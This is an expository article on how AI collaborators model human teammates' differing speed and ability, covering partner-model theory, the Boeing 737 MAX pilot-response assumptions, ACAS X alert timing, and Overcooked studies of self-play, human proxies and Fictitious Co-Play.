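# How AI collaborators should model the differing speeds and abilities of individual human teammates

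## What it means to model a teammate's speed and ability

Human–AI teaming is a field of research and engineering on people and AI systems that work on the same task towards a shared goal. The AI might be a robot on an assembly line, a car that returns control to its driver, or a player in a cooperative video game. To do its share well, it has to predict what its human partner will do next, whether they can do it, and when they will finish. Its partner model is whatever it uses to make those predictions. The model can be explicit, such as an estimate that a person can lift ten kilos, or implicit, such as a schedule that works only if the person never pauses.

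Suppose a household robot shares chores with someone new, and each time they come to a heavy box, the person walks past and leaves it for the robot. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show how little such behaviour reveals about what a person can do. The person may have decided that robots should carry boxes, or may be unable to lift one. If the robot clears the hall and counts on the person to bring the second box, the plan works in the first case but fails in the second. After three boxes, the robot should probably keep both explanations open, carry the box itself, and avoid any plan that depends on the person being able to lift.

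### Capability, skill, speed and preference

A person's capabilities determine which actions they can carry out, and their preferences determine which of those actions they would rather take. Tisnikar and colleagues make this distinction exact by representing the two in different parts of their model. They write a partner's capabilities as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each ability. These digits affect the transition function, which gives the next state of the world for each state and pair of actions. If an action needs an ability the person lacks, the state doesn't change. For example, a box stays on the floor when someone who can't lift it tries to. Preferences enter through the reward function, which ranks the remaining possibilities. A preference can therefore explain why someone leaves a box they could lift, but even a strong preference doesn't make a person able to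 lift it.

Recording capability as one or zero leaves out skill, which is how well or how reliably a person does what they are able to do. Someone who gets a box upstairs nine times in ten and someone who drops it every other time would both get a one, but a robot deciding who should carry the china needs to know how reliable each of them is.

Speed covers two easily confused quantities: response time, which is how long a person takes to react to an event, and duration, which is how long they take to finish a step. A person may turn round as soon as a robot beeps and then need two minutes to climb the stairs. Measured response time also depends on which action counts as the response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle and then ask the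 driver to take over. Some researchers measure response time up to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. The review uses the first deliberate steering or braking instead, because returning one's hands to the wheel is closer to a reflex and varies little between situations. A system that used the hands-on-wheel time to predict when drivers would start steering would expect them to be ready too soon.

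The AI sees only behaviour, which is usually described as a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. The person's policy at the box might be "leave it" with probability 0.9 and "lift it" with probability 0.1. That may predict very well what the person will do at the next box without explaining why, but the cause matters when the task changes. Someone who leaves boxes because of a bad shoulder will probably also leave the top shelf undusted, whereas someone who just dislikes carrying may be happy to reach up and dust it. Tisnikar and colleagues therefore prefer to carry an estimate of capability from one task to the next.

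Effort also makes ability harder to judge, since a person who fails may be weak or may not have tried. People seem to distinguish ability from effort when they judge each other. Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023), in *Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence and effort*, had participants watch pairs of contestants try to lift a box, first alone and then together. Participants knew that the box needed 5 points of strength on a scale of 10, so a contestant of strength 5 could lift it with full effort and one of strength 10 with half. The prize for a solo lift rose from $10 in the first round to $20 in the second. A contestant who failed for $10 and succeeded for $20 had presumably tried harder, since strength would hardly change between rounds. Zimmerman (2025), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman*, repeated the experiment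 with 50 people. When both contestants had failed alone in both rounds, participants still gave the pair a 43 percent chance, on average, of lifting the box together. This is sensible, because two people who are each slightly too weak to lift a box alone may be able to lift it together.

Judgements like that 43 percent are useful to a planner only if they are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed frequencies. If a partner model gives a person a 70 percent chance of finishing within a minute, they should do so on about 70 percent of such occasions. Calibration isn't enough, though. If half of all people can lift the box, a model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated across the population but doesn't help the planner decide whether a particular person should lift it.

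### One person on different days

*The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) lists preferences, capabilities, knowledge, intentions and favoured strategies among the ways human partners differ, and adds that these can change during a long interaction. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) separates the differences between people on a single occasion from two kinds of change within one person: slow change over years or decades, which is sometimes permanent, and fluctuation over days or weeks. It reports that reaction time fluctuates within a person roughly as much as it differs between people. For more complex tasks such as reasoning and memory, the ratio of within-person to between-person variability had a median of 0.54 and ranged from 0.28 to 0.78.

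Variation this large makes it hard to learn a partner's speed from a single session. If two people's reaction times differ on one afternoon, the gap may reflect temporary variation as much as a lasting difference between them. These figures come from cognitive tests, and people's speed at carrying boxes or assembling parts could vary either more or less.

Some changes in a teammate's speed and ability follow a trend, because people get better at jobs the more often they do them. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* points out that this complicates dividing up work, since the person who is best at a task now may not be the one who would learn it fastest. A robot that takes over every slow step also takes away the practice that would have made the person quicker. People can also learn quickly. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll,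 Shah and colleagues, 2019), players worked out an AI partner's fixed habits within a single game and stepped out of its way.

Fatigue usually makes a teammate slower or less able. Zhao and colleagues describe a robot that reads a partner's muscle activity and takes over more of the physical effort once fatigue reaches a set threshold. The robot is responding to the person's current state, which an average of their past performance would miss. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a pull towards sleep, from fatigue, which a driver can build up through hard mental work or long, dull monitoring without feeling sleepy. A system that watches for signs of sleepiness could therefore overlook a fatigued driver.

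Pressure can make people act faster but perform worse. In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with very little time took over sooner but drove worse. In a model that recorded only response times, these drivers would have appeared to improve.

### Why overestimating a partner is costly in cooperation

An AI can overestimate or underestimate a person, and the consequences depend on whether the two are opponents or teammates. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small game trees. In each, the AI moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the AI wrongly expects the human to play optimally.

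The first game is competitive, so the human wants the AI's reward to be as low as possible. The AI judges each branch by the lowest reward the human could leave it with. It chooses the right branch because it would get at least 3 there. The human then makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7.

In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The AI now judges each branch by its best outcome, because it expects the human to help reach that outcome. The left branch contains an 8, so the AI goes left. The human again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

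The reason applies beyond this example. In the competitive game, the AI picks the move with the highest minimum, which is 3 here. No human reply can give it less than that, so a blunder can only help. A better model of a weak opponent might win the AI still more, but it is guaranteed the 3 without one. In the shared-reward game, the AI picks the move with the highest maximum, which is 8 here. The result can't exceed 8, and any departure from perfect play either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

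Whether the AI should go left depends on the probability p that the human finds the good reply. Going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average. Suppose, as our own addition to the example, that going right is worth 5 whatever the human does. Left is then better only if 1 + 7p is more than 5, so p has to be above 4/7, or about 57 percent. An AI that puts p at 0.95 when it is really 0.2 goes left expecting 7.65 but gets 2.4 on average, less than half of the 5 it would certainly have got by going right.

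Underestimating a teammate also hurts the team. If the AI puts p at 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it goes right and takes the 5, and the team forgoes an average of 7.3. This loss is harder to notice because the AI receives exactly what it predicted, and a robot that always carries the box itself never finds out whether the person could have carried it.

The same reasoning applies to time. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, a planner did badly when paired with a program that imitated human players. Much of the loss seemed to arise because the planner planned for a partner that moved optimally, while its actual partner was far slower.

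### Uniform partners and superhuman partners

That planner assumed a superhuman partner, meaning one who is faster, more able or more reliable than people really are. An AI can also assume a uniform partner, meaning it makes the same predictions for everyone. The two errors are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a system can make either one alone.

Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, took the body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel and looked for men who were about average on ten dimensions useful for clothing. He used a generous definition of average, roughly the middle 30 percent on each dimension. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were average in height, and 302 of those were also average in chest circumference. Only 12 remained after the sixth measurement, and none after the tenth. Body size isn't ability, but the same arithmetic applies to any model of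 a teammate that combines several traits. A person with average strength, reach, response time and patience may be very hard to find, even if each average is correct.

A uniform assumption can even err on the generous side. Daniels also gives the example of a doorway built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch, which lets 95 percent of the Air Force population through without stooping. Choosing a standard for time is harder. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average response time ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another, with an overall average of 2.72. The distribution has a long tail of slow responders, so a car that allowed every driver the average time would give the slowest drivers too little.

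An AI's predictions can be right on average even if it ignores the differences between its teammates. Imagine two warehouse workers, one of whom usually packs a crate in 60 seconds and the other in 100. An AI with a uniform model predicts 80 seconds for both. It is wrong by 20 seconds for each worker, but the two errors cancel out in the average. Another AI keeps a separate record for each worker but plans from their personal bests, 45 and 80 seconds. It correctly predicts who is faster but expects both to finish too early. A designer who checks only the average error will notice the second AI's mistake but miss the first AI's uniform assumption.

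An AI makes both errors when it predicts its partner's actions by asking what it would do itself. Tisnikar and colleagues call this one of the simplest techniques available, and it assumes that the partner has the AI's own capabilities and follows the same policy. Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, builds in this assumption. As a result, agents can develop signals that human experts and beginners alike would miss. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play.

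### Four answers

Designers have tried four broad ways of dealing with partners who differ:

- Design for a standard human: fix one allowance of time and ability, preferably one that covers slower and weaker people, and apply it to everybody.
- Train against a varied population: have the AI practise with many different simulated partners, so that its policy holds up with a person it has never met.
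- Estimate the individual: infer from this person's behaviour what they can do and how long they take, and plan around the result.
- Leave pace and division of work to the person: let them decide when the next step starts and who does it, so that the AI has less to predict.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues, who support training with a varied population of partners, argue in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that working with people requires adapting quickly to individual strengths, weaknesses and preferences, and that agents trained by self-play overfit to the partners they trained with. Tisnikar and colleagues, who favour estimating the individual, agree about the need to adapt but doubt that a varied population is enough. They argue that a policy that copes with many partners usually contains no explicit model of the current one and doesn't carry over to a new task. According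 to Zhao and colleagues, estimating the individual helps only if people differ on the feature the AI learns and if knowing it lets the AI change its behaviour in a useful way. For example, if a robot would carry a box in any case, learning whether the person can lift it doesn't help the team with that chore.

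## Designing for a standard human: pilot response times

Manufacturers can seldom estimate how an individual pilot will respond when an airliner's controls fail. A pilot may fly for decades without meeting a particular failure, so nobody has a record of how that pilot handles it, and the airline can roster any qualified crew. Manufacturers therefore design for a standard pilot. Under US regulations, a crew must be able to counter a fault in an automatic control system "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, also provides numbers in its guidance. Its *Draft AC 25.671-X* (2022), for example, has a table of reaction times for different flight conditions.

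### The case for one fixed assumption

The best argument for assuming a fixed response time is that engineers can check a design against it before anyone flies. If the standard gives pilots four seconds to respond, engineers can trigger a failure in a simulator, wait four seconds before correcting it, and see whether the aircraft recovers. Two manufacturers who apply the same standard get comparable results, and the regulator can reject a design that fails. A system that learns each pilot's pace would be much harder to approve, because its behaviour depends on data it hasn't yet collected.

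A fixed design is also easier to teach, because what a pilot learns in one cockpit holds in the next. Automation that changes its share of the work, or lets the pilot change it, is somewhat less predictable. A fixed design doesn't have to assume an average pilot, either. A regulator can choose a slow pilot as the standard, just as the Air Force doorway had a fixed height that let 95 percent of men through without stooping.

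This depends on pilots being allowed enough time to respond and on the test resembling the real emergency. The Boeing 737 MAX had problems with both.

### The standard pilot behind MCAS

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a single sensor showed a high enough angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

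A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. To judge how dangerous that would be, Boeing had to predict what pilots would do. After two MAX aircraft had crashed, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out Boeing's assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the movement and could override it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that the pilot would act immediately to trim away the extra force on the control column, and that trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

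On this basis Boeing rated the failure "major", which is more serious than "minor" but less so than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure can reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for the equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic model of the pilots lowered the standard that the machine itself had to meet.

Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On a real flight, a false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the column, along with alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots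 had a single problem with an obvious symptom, so they didn't have to work out which of several warnings to deal with first, as a crew in the air did.

### Three crews, three responses

Three crews faced this failure on passenger flights, and each responded differently. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing the pattern. The captain then cut off electric power to the stabiliser trim. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

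Another crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, and the readings from its two sensors still differed by about 20 degrees. MCAS first pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. Later, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and they kept trimming against it. They didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

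On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 9 seconds. The captain began to trim against it about 3 seconds after it stopped, but only partly undid the movement. After MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure for a runaway stabiliser requires. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact they seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

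It is hard to say even how fast the Ethiopian captain responded. He used the trim switches 3 seconds after the movement ended but 12 seconds after it began, and he used the cutout later still. As with drivers taking back control of a car, the response time depends on when timing starts and which action ends it. The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed would have passed a test of only whether they countered the first movement. But they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser and cut off the trim, and allowing more time for the first reaction wouldn't have solved that problem.

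The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses hadn't adequately allowed for the effect of several simultaneous alerts, and that the FAA's guidance didn't make clear that manufacturers should do so. It stressed that it hadn't analysed the accident pilots' actions, which it left to the investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

### Four seconds or ten

A year later, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to the report, FAA guidance indicated that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents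 but couldn't find any record of telling the FAA. It eventually determined that pilots could react in four seconds or less, which Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes as one of the factors behind the "major" rating. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect.

One slow run by one pilot is little evidence about pilots in general, but older research suggests that 10 seconds may have been quite ordinary. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), describes simulator studies from the early 1980s of alerts that need immediate action. Pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect the message, 5 to 6 to decide what to do, and 1 to 2 to begin doing it, for a total of 8 to 11 seconds. A well-practised emergency procedure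 might shorten the decision, but on these figures a four-second allowance would run out while the pilot was still deciding.

The error was especially serious because Boeing relied on the pilot as a backup. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, since the trained pilot was part of the system. Most MAX pilots had only just learned that MCAS existed. In 2016 the FAA had approved Boeing's request to remove it from the flight crew manual.

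In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to an MCAS malfunction. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 30-year life if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. If predicted crashes rise in proportion to the pilot failure rate, assuming five failures in 100 would have given more than 75. When the FAA did this analysis, two crews were known to have faced the malfunction, and one had crashed. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, especially since a crash prompted the analysis, but they gave little support for one in 100.

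### What the FAA has changed since

Two of the NTSB's seven recommendations concern how to check such assumptions. In A-19-13, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools and methods for validating what manufacturers assume about pilots' recognition and response. In A-19-14, it asked the FAA to write those tools into its regulations and guidance, and to re-examine the assumptions its guidance already permits.

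In December 2020, Congress passed a law that, according to the FAA's summary (2021), bars the agency from approving a new or amended design unless the manufacturer has accounted for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The law also ordered an expert review of the assumptions already in use.

Requiring manufacturers to make realistic assumptions doesn't give them a way to find out what is realistic, and progress on A-19-13 has been slower. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) looked for guidance on validating assumptions about crew behaviour in hazard assessments, concluded that none existed, and proposed that the industry create a method (GAMA, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*, 2023). The following year, Cardosi and colleagues searched the scientific literature and judged the published data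 insufficient for checking manufacturers' assumptions. Manufacturers collect response times but treat them as proprietary and rarely publish them. Cardosi and colleagues suggested that the FAA consider building a repository of pilot performance data.

In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems, and its *Control Systems—General* (2024) gave new guidance on flight controls, including trim. Both concern the part of the certification process that A-19-14 addresses, but neither is a tool for measuring how pilots respond. Two months later, the FAA's research advisory committee, REDAC (2024), was still urging that research on crew alerting begin as soon as possible. In December 2024, GAMA published a method for predicting crew errors, and in December 2025 it published a guide to choosing representative pilots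 for tests.

Researchers disagree about whether the missing tool should produce probabilities. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has built models of how likely a crew is to run out of time or make a mistake during a procedure, and suggests using them in certification. Cardosi and colleagues think it is misguided to give crews failure rates as if they were components. They argue that pilots, unlike identical valves, behave differently under identical conditions, and that there is no prototypical pilot whose results hold for the rest. That is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but one is still needed, because a manufacturer who assumes an immediate and correct response has in effect set the probability of failure at zero.

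### Choosing a percentile

A better standard pilot would start from a distribution of response times, with the regulator deciding how much of it to cover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that response times to some alert are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits response times because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of slow responses. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, be 0.6. The share of responses slower than t seconds is then

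1 − Φ(ln(t/3) / 0.6),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For t = 5, ln(5/3)/0.6 is about 0.85, and about 20 percent of responses are slower than that. To cover 95 percent, the designer needs the point 1.645 standard deviations above the median, which is 3 × e^(1.645 × 0.6), or about 8 seconds.

| Time allowed | Responses that take longer |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% |
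| 4 seconds | 32% |
| 5 seconds | 20% |
| 8 seconds | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 1% |

The average response in this example is 3.6 seconds, which is above the median because the slowest responses raise it. A designer who allowed 3.6 seconds would still give too little time in 38 percent of cases. Each further gain in coverage also takes more time than the last. Going from 80 to 95 percent takes 3 extra seconds, and going from 95 to 99 percent takes another 4.

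Small tests often miss the slowest crews. Cardosi and colleagues note that when the FAA evaluates what training pilots need for a new aircraft, it usually tests two or three crews besides its own pilots. If 20 percent of crews need more than 5 seconds to respond, three crews chosen at random will all respond within 5 seconds about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The FAA would have to test 59 crews to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the slowest 5 percent. Cardosi and colleagues also advise treating simulator results as a best case, so an allowance that covers 95 percent of test responses may cover fewer real ones. Only later data can show whether it does.

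### When to issue an alert

Giving pilots more time to respond to a collision warning means warning them earlier, when it is less certain that the other aircraft is a threat. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry, first points out nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. TCAS is designed for a pilot who begins the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, and who responds within 2.5 seconds if the system later strengthens or reverses the advisory.

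Cardosi and colleagues describe early simulator trials in which pilots took between 1 and 7 seconds to move the controls after a resolution advisory. In a later study, where a traffic alert came 40 seconds earlier and pilots received several advisories during the simulation, response times fell to under 2 seconds. But pilots took longer than normal when an advisory reversed, for example from descend to climb, a case where TCAS allows them less time.

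James Chryssanthacopoulos and Mykel Kochenderfer, whose work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory underlies a newer family of systems called ACAS X, treated the pilot's response as probabilistic. They represented an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. The state includes the positions and vertical speeds of the aircraft, the advisory in force and whether the pilot is following it. A pilot who hasn't yet responded has some probability of starting to do so at the next step. Collisions carry a very large penalty and alerts a small one. A computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, calculating which action has the lowest expected penalty in every state, and stores the results in a table that the system can look up in flight.

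The response times from the lognormal example show how this changes the timing of an alert. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 encounters that look risky, 100 will end in a collision unless the pilot starts to manoeuvre in time. Real encounters are far less dangerous, but round numbers make the trade-off easier to follow. If the alert leaves the pilot 5 seconds to start, about 20 of the 100 pilots will be too late. With 6 seconds it is about 12, with 7 about 8, and with 8 about 5. In this hypothetical, each extra second of warning also adds 300 needless alerts, because some of the other aircraft would have turned away anyway.

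If every pilot responds within 5 seconds, a 5-second warning prevents every collision, and an earlier alert seems to add only false alarms. If response times vary according to the distribution, extending the warning from 5 seconds to 6 prevents about seven collisions, with about 41 needless alerts for each collision prevented. That ratio rises to about 67 for the extension from 6 seconds to 7, and about 108 from 7 to 8. A designer who would accept 100 needless alerts to prevent one collision should therefore allow 7 seconds. If better tracking halved the false alarms, it would be worth warning pilots even earlier.

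A full Markov decision process makes this comparison separately for every state, so it has no single warning time. Its choice of when to issue the first advisory also accounts for the possibility that the system will need to issue a stronger one if the pilot hasn't started to climb after a few seconds.

Congress has considered making the change compulsory through the ALERT Act, one response to the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The March 2026 version would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant meant for them, according to a summary by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026). The deadline would be the end of 2031, or the end of 2033 if new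 performance standards called for further upgrades, and the FAA could extend either by up to two years, so some airliners could keep TCAS's fixed delays well into the 2030s.

### Who is slow, and when

ACAS X drops the assumption that pilots always respond on time, but it applies the same probabilities to every pilot. Designing for the 95th percentile has the same limit, because it sets the share of responses that will be too slow without identifying which pilots or occasions they will come from.

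The standard covers 95 percent of responses. The other 5 percent, which take more than 8 seconds, could be spread evenly across pilots, at one in 20 alerts each, or could come mostly from a few people. Suppose that half of the variance in the lognormal example comes from lasting differences between pilots and half from variation within each pilot, roughly the split Vaughan and Birney reported for reaction times in cognitive tests. A pilot of typical speed would then need more than 8 seconds about once in 100 alerts. A pilot with a median of 4.6 seconds, slower than about five in six colleagues, would need more than 8 seconds about 10 times in 100, and one with a median of 7 seconds would do so 38 times in 100.

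Circumstances can affect response time as much as differences between pilots do. If several simultaneous alarms doubled the median response time from 3 seconds to 6, an allowance of 8 seconds would be too short 32 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Boeing's simulator tests left out this kind of difference in circumstances.

Repeated unintended MCAS activations also add to the risk, although Boeing had judged them no worse than a single one. If a crew has a 5 percent chance of responding late to each activation, and the chances are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of responding late at least once in 20 activations. One crew's responses aren't really independent, since practice may speed them up and fatigue may slow them down, and a percentile for a single response accounts for neither effect.

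Average response times can easily leave out people who never respond correctly. Cardosi and colleagues describe a 2015 French simulator study in which the automation unexpectedly levelled off during a descent because continuing would have made the aircraft go too fast. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed. They took 18 seconds on average, which excludes the other nine. When the cockpit display showed the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly and faster.

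## Training one agent to work with many kinds of partner

An AI that shares a kitchen or a workbench with someone has to keep choosing its own actions, and allowing for one slow partner won't prepare it for a quick one who does things in a different order. Agents trained only with copies of themselves did badly with people, so researchers turned to training them with a varied population of simulated partners.

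### Why self-play fails with people

Most cooperative tasks have several equally good solutions, and an agent trained with copies of itself (self-play) settles on one of them. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right. If an agent and its copy always step left, they never collide, so training never rewards the agent for coping with a partner who steps right.

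*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents trained the same way from other random starting points. The four destinations can be divided among the four agents in 24 ways, and each training run can settle on a different one. If four agents from separate runs each headed for a destination fixed at random, they would cover all four only about 9 percent of the time (24 in 256).

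Those partners were all expert players, so an agent can fail even with an unfamiliar partner as skilled as itself. People are also slower and make more mistakes, which puts the agent in situations it didn't encounter in training. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved in games with agents, and a self-play agent has seldom trained with a partner who stands still.

### Learning from recorded players

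Carroll and colleagues measured this failure in 2019 with their simplified version of Overcooked. Two players control chefs in a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

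The five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that players easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to move around the kitchen in the same direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the best plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

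Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and got 12 to 17 usable games for each kitchen. They used these games to build human proxies by behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict what a player did in each situation. They made one proxy from half of the recordings for training agents and another from the other half for testing. The proxies sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers had them take a random action after three steps in the same place. In the first three kitchens, most proxies scored about as well as an average person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

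The researchers then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with the first proxy. In most kitchens, an agent that started out with a competent proxy learned to let the proxy do all the work. They therefore began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the proxy. For comparison, they trained one agent purely in self-play and another in a population of three agents that learned together. Both did very well with the kind of partner they had trained with. With the test proxy, though, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people, and the proxy-trained agent scored higher than both.

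Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of agent. The proxy-trained agent scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues think the differences depended on how well the proxy imitated people and how well the agent's training went. Both went well in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. In those cases, the agent and a person outscored pairs of people. From the other starting position, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the agent had trained with a poor imitation of a person and did less well.

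The result's statistical significance depends on which games are counted. The researchers left out 41 games, many of them because people seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way, instead of trying to score. The advantage over self-play was statistically significant without the uncooperative games (p = 0.01) but fell just short when they were included (p = 0.06). People may well test a new robot in the same way, so the weaker result could be the more realistic one.

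Carroll and colleagues also tested each agent as a partner model by using its policy to predict the person's next action. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the policy assigned to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. Guessing evenly among the six actions scores ln 6, or about 1.8, while assigning the right action a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9.

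The proxies predicted people fairly well, but the self-play agents predicted them poorly. The self-play agents were so often confident and wrong that the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the calculation from breaking down. This made the self-play agents look better than they were, because a probability of one in a million received a loss of 6.9 instead of 13.8.

The proxy behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations in training, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population hadn't helped, but they accepted that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

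### The best response to a pool of partners

Later researchers pursued that possibility by training an agent with a whole pool of partners. If the pool has n partners, and J(π, pᵢ) is the average score of policy π with partner pᵢ, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

(1/n) × [J(π, p₁) + J(π, p₂) + … + J(π, pₙ)].

Researchers call this policy the best response to the pool, and it depends on who is in the pool. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a certain 5 points on the right and a gamble on the left, which scores 8 if the partner finds the good reply and 1 otherwise. Going left is worth more on average only if the partner finds the good reply more than 57 percent of the time. If every partner in the pool finds it 95 percent of the time, the agent learns to go left. If equal numbers of partners find it 95, 50 and 20 percent of the time, the average is 55 percent, so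 going left is worth 4.85 points and the agent learns to go right.

An agent with a memory can do better if it can tell from a partner's earlier moves which group they belong to. It can then go left with the strong partners, for an average of 7.65, and right with everyone else, which raises its average over the pool to about 5.9. Training can produce this behaviour without an explicit estimate of ability, although some later agents do infer the partner's strategy. The agent can learn these distinctions only if the pool contains the relevant kinds of partner, so much of the research is about how to fill the pool.

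### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues filled their pool with self-play agents at different stages of training. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent every 10 million steps during a run of a billion steps.
3. Keep three copies of each agent: the untrained one, the one whose score is closest to half the final score, and the fully trained one. This gives 96 partners.
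4. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning, and train a new agent that plays each game with one of them, drawn at random.

The partners can't adapt, so the new agent has to. The less skilled partners need no extra training because they are early versions of agents that the researchers had to train anyway.

Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the fully trained partners to find out how much the weaker ones helped. They tested both agents with new partners and measured the average number of soups delivered per game.

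| Test partner | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained only with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with untrained partners predictably helped with other untrained partners. The result with the human proxy is more informative because neither agent had trained with an imitation of a person. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks instead of their skill raised the score with the proxy only from 4.7 to 7.0. Increasing the pool from 32 self-play agents to 128 made little difference, with the FCP agent delivering 10.8 soups.

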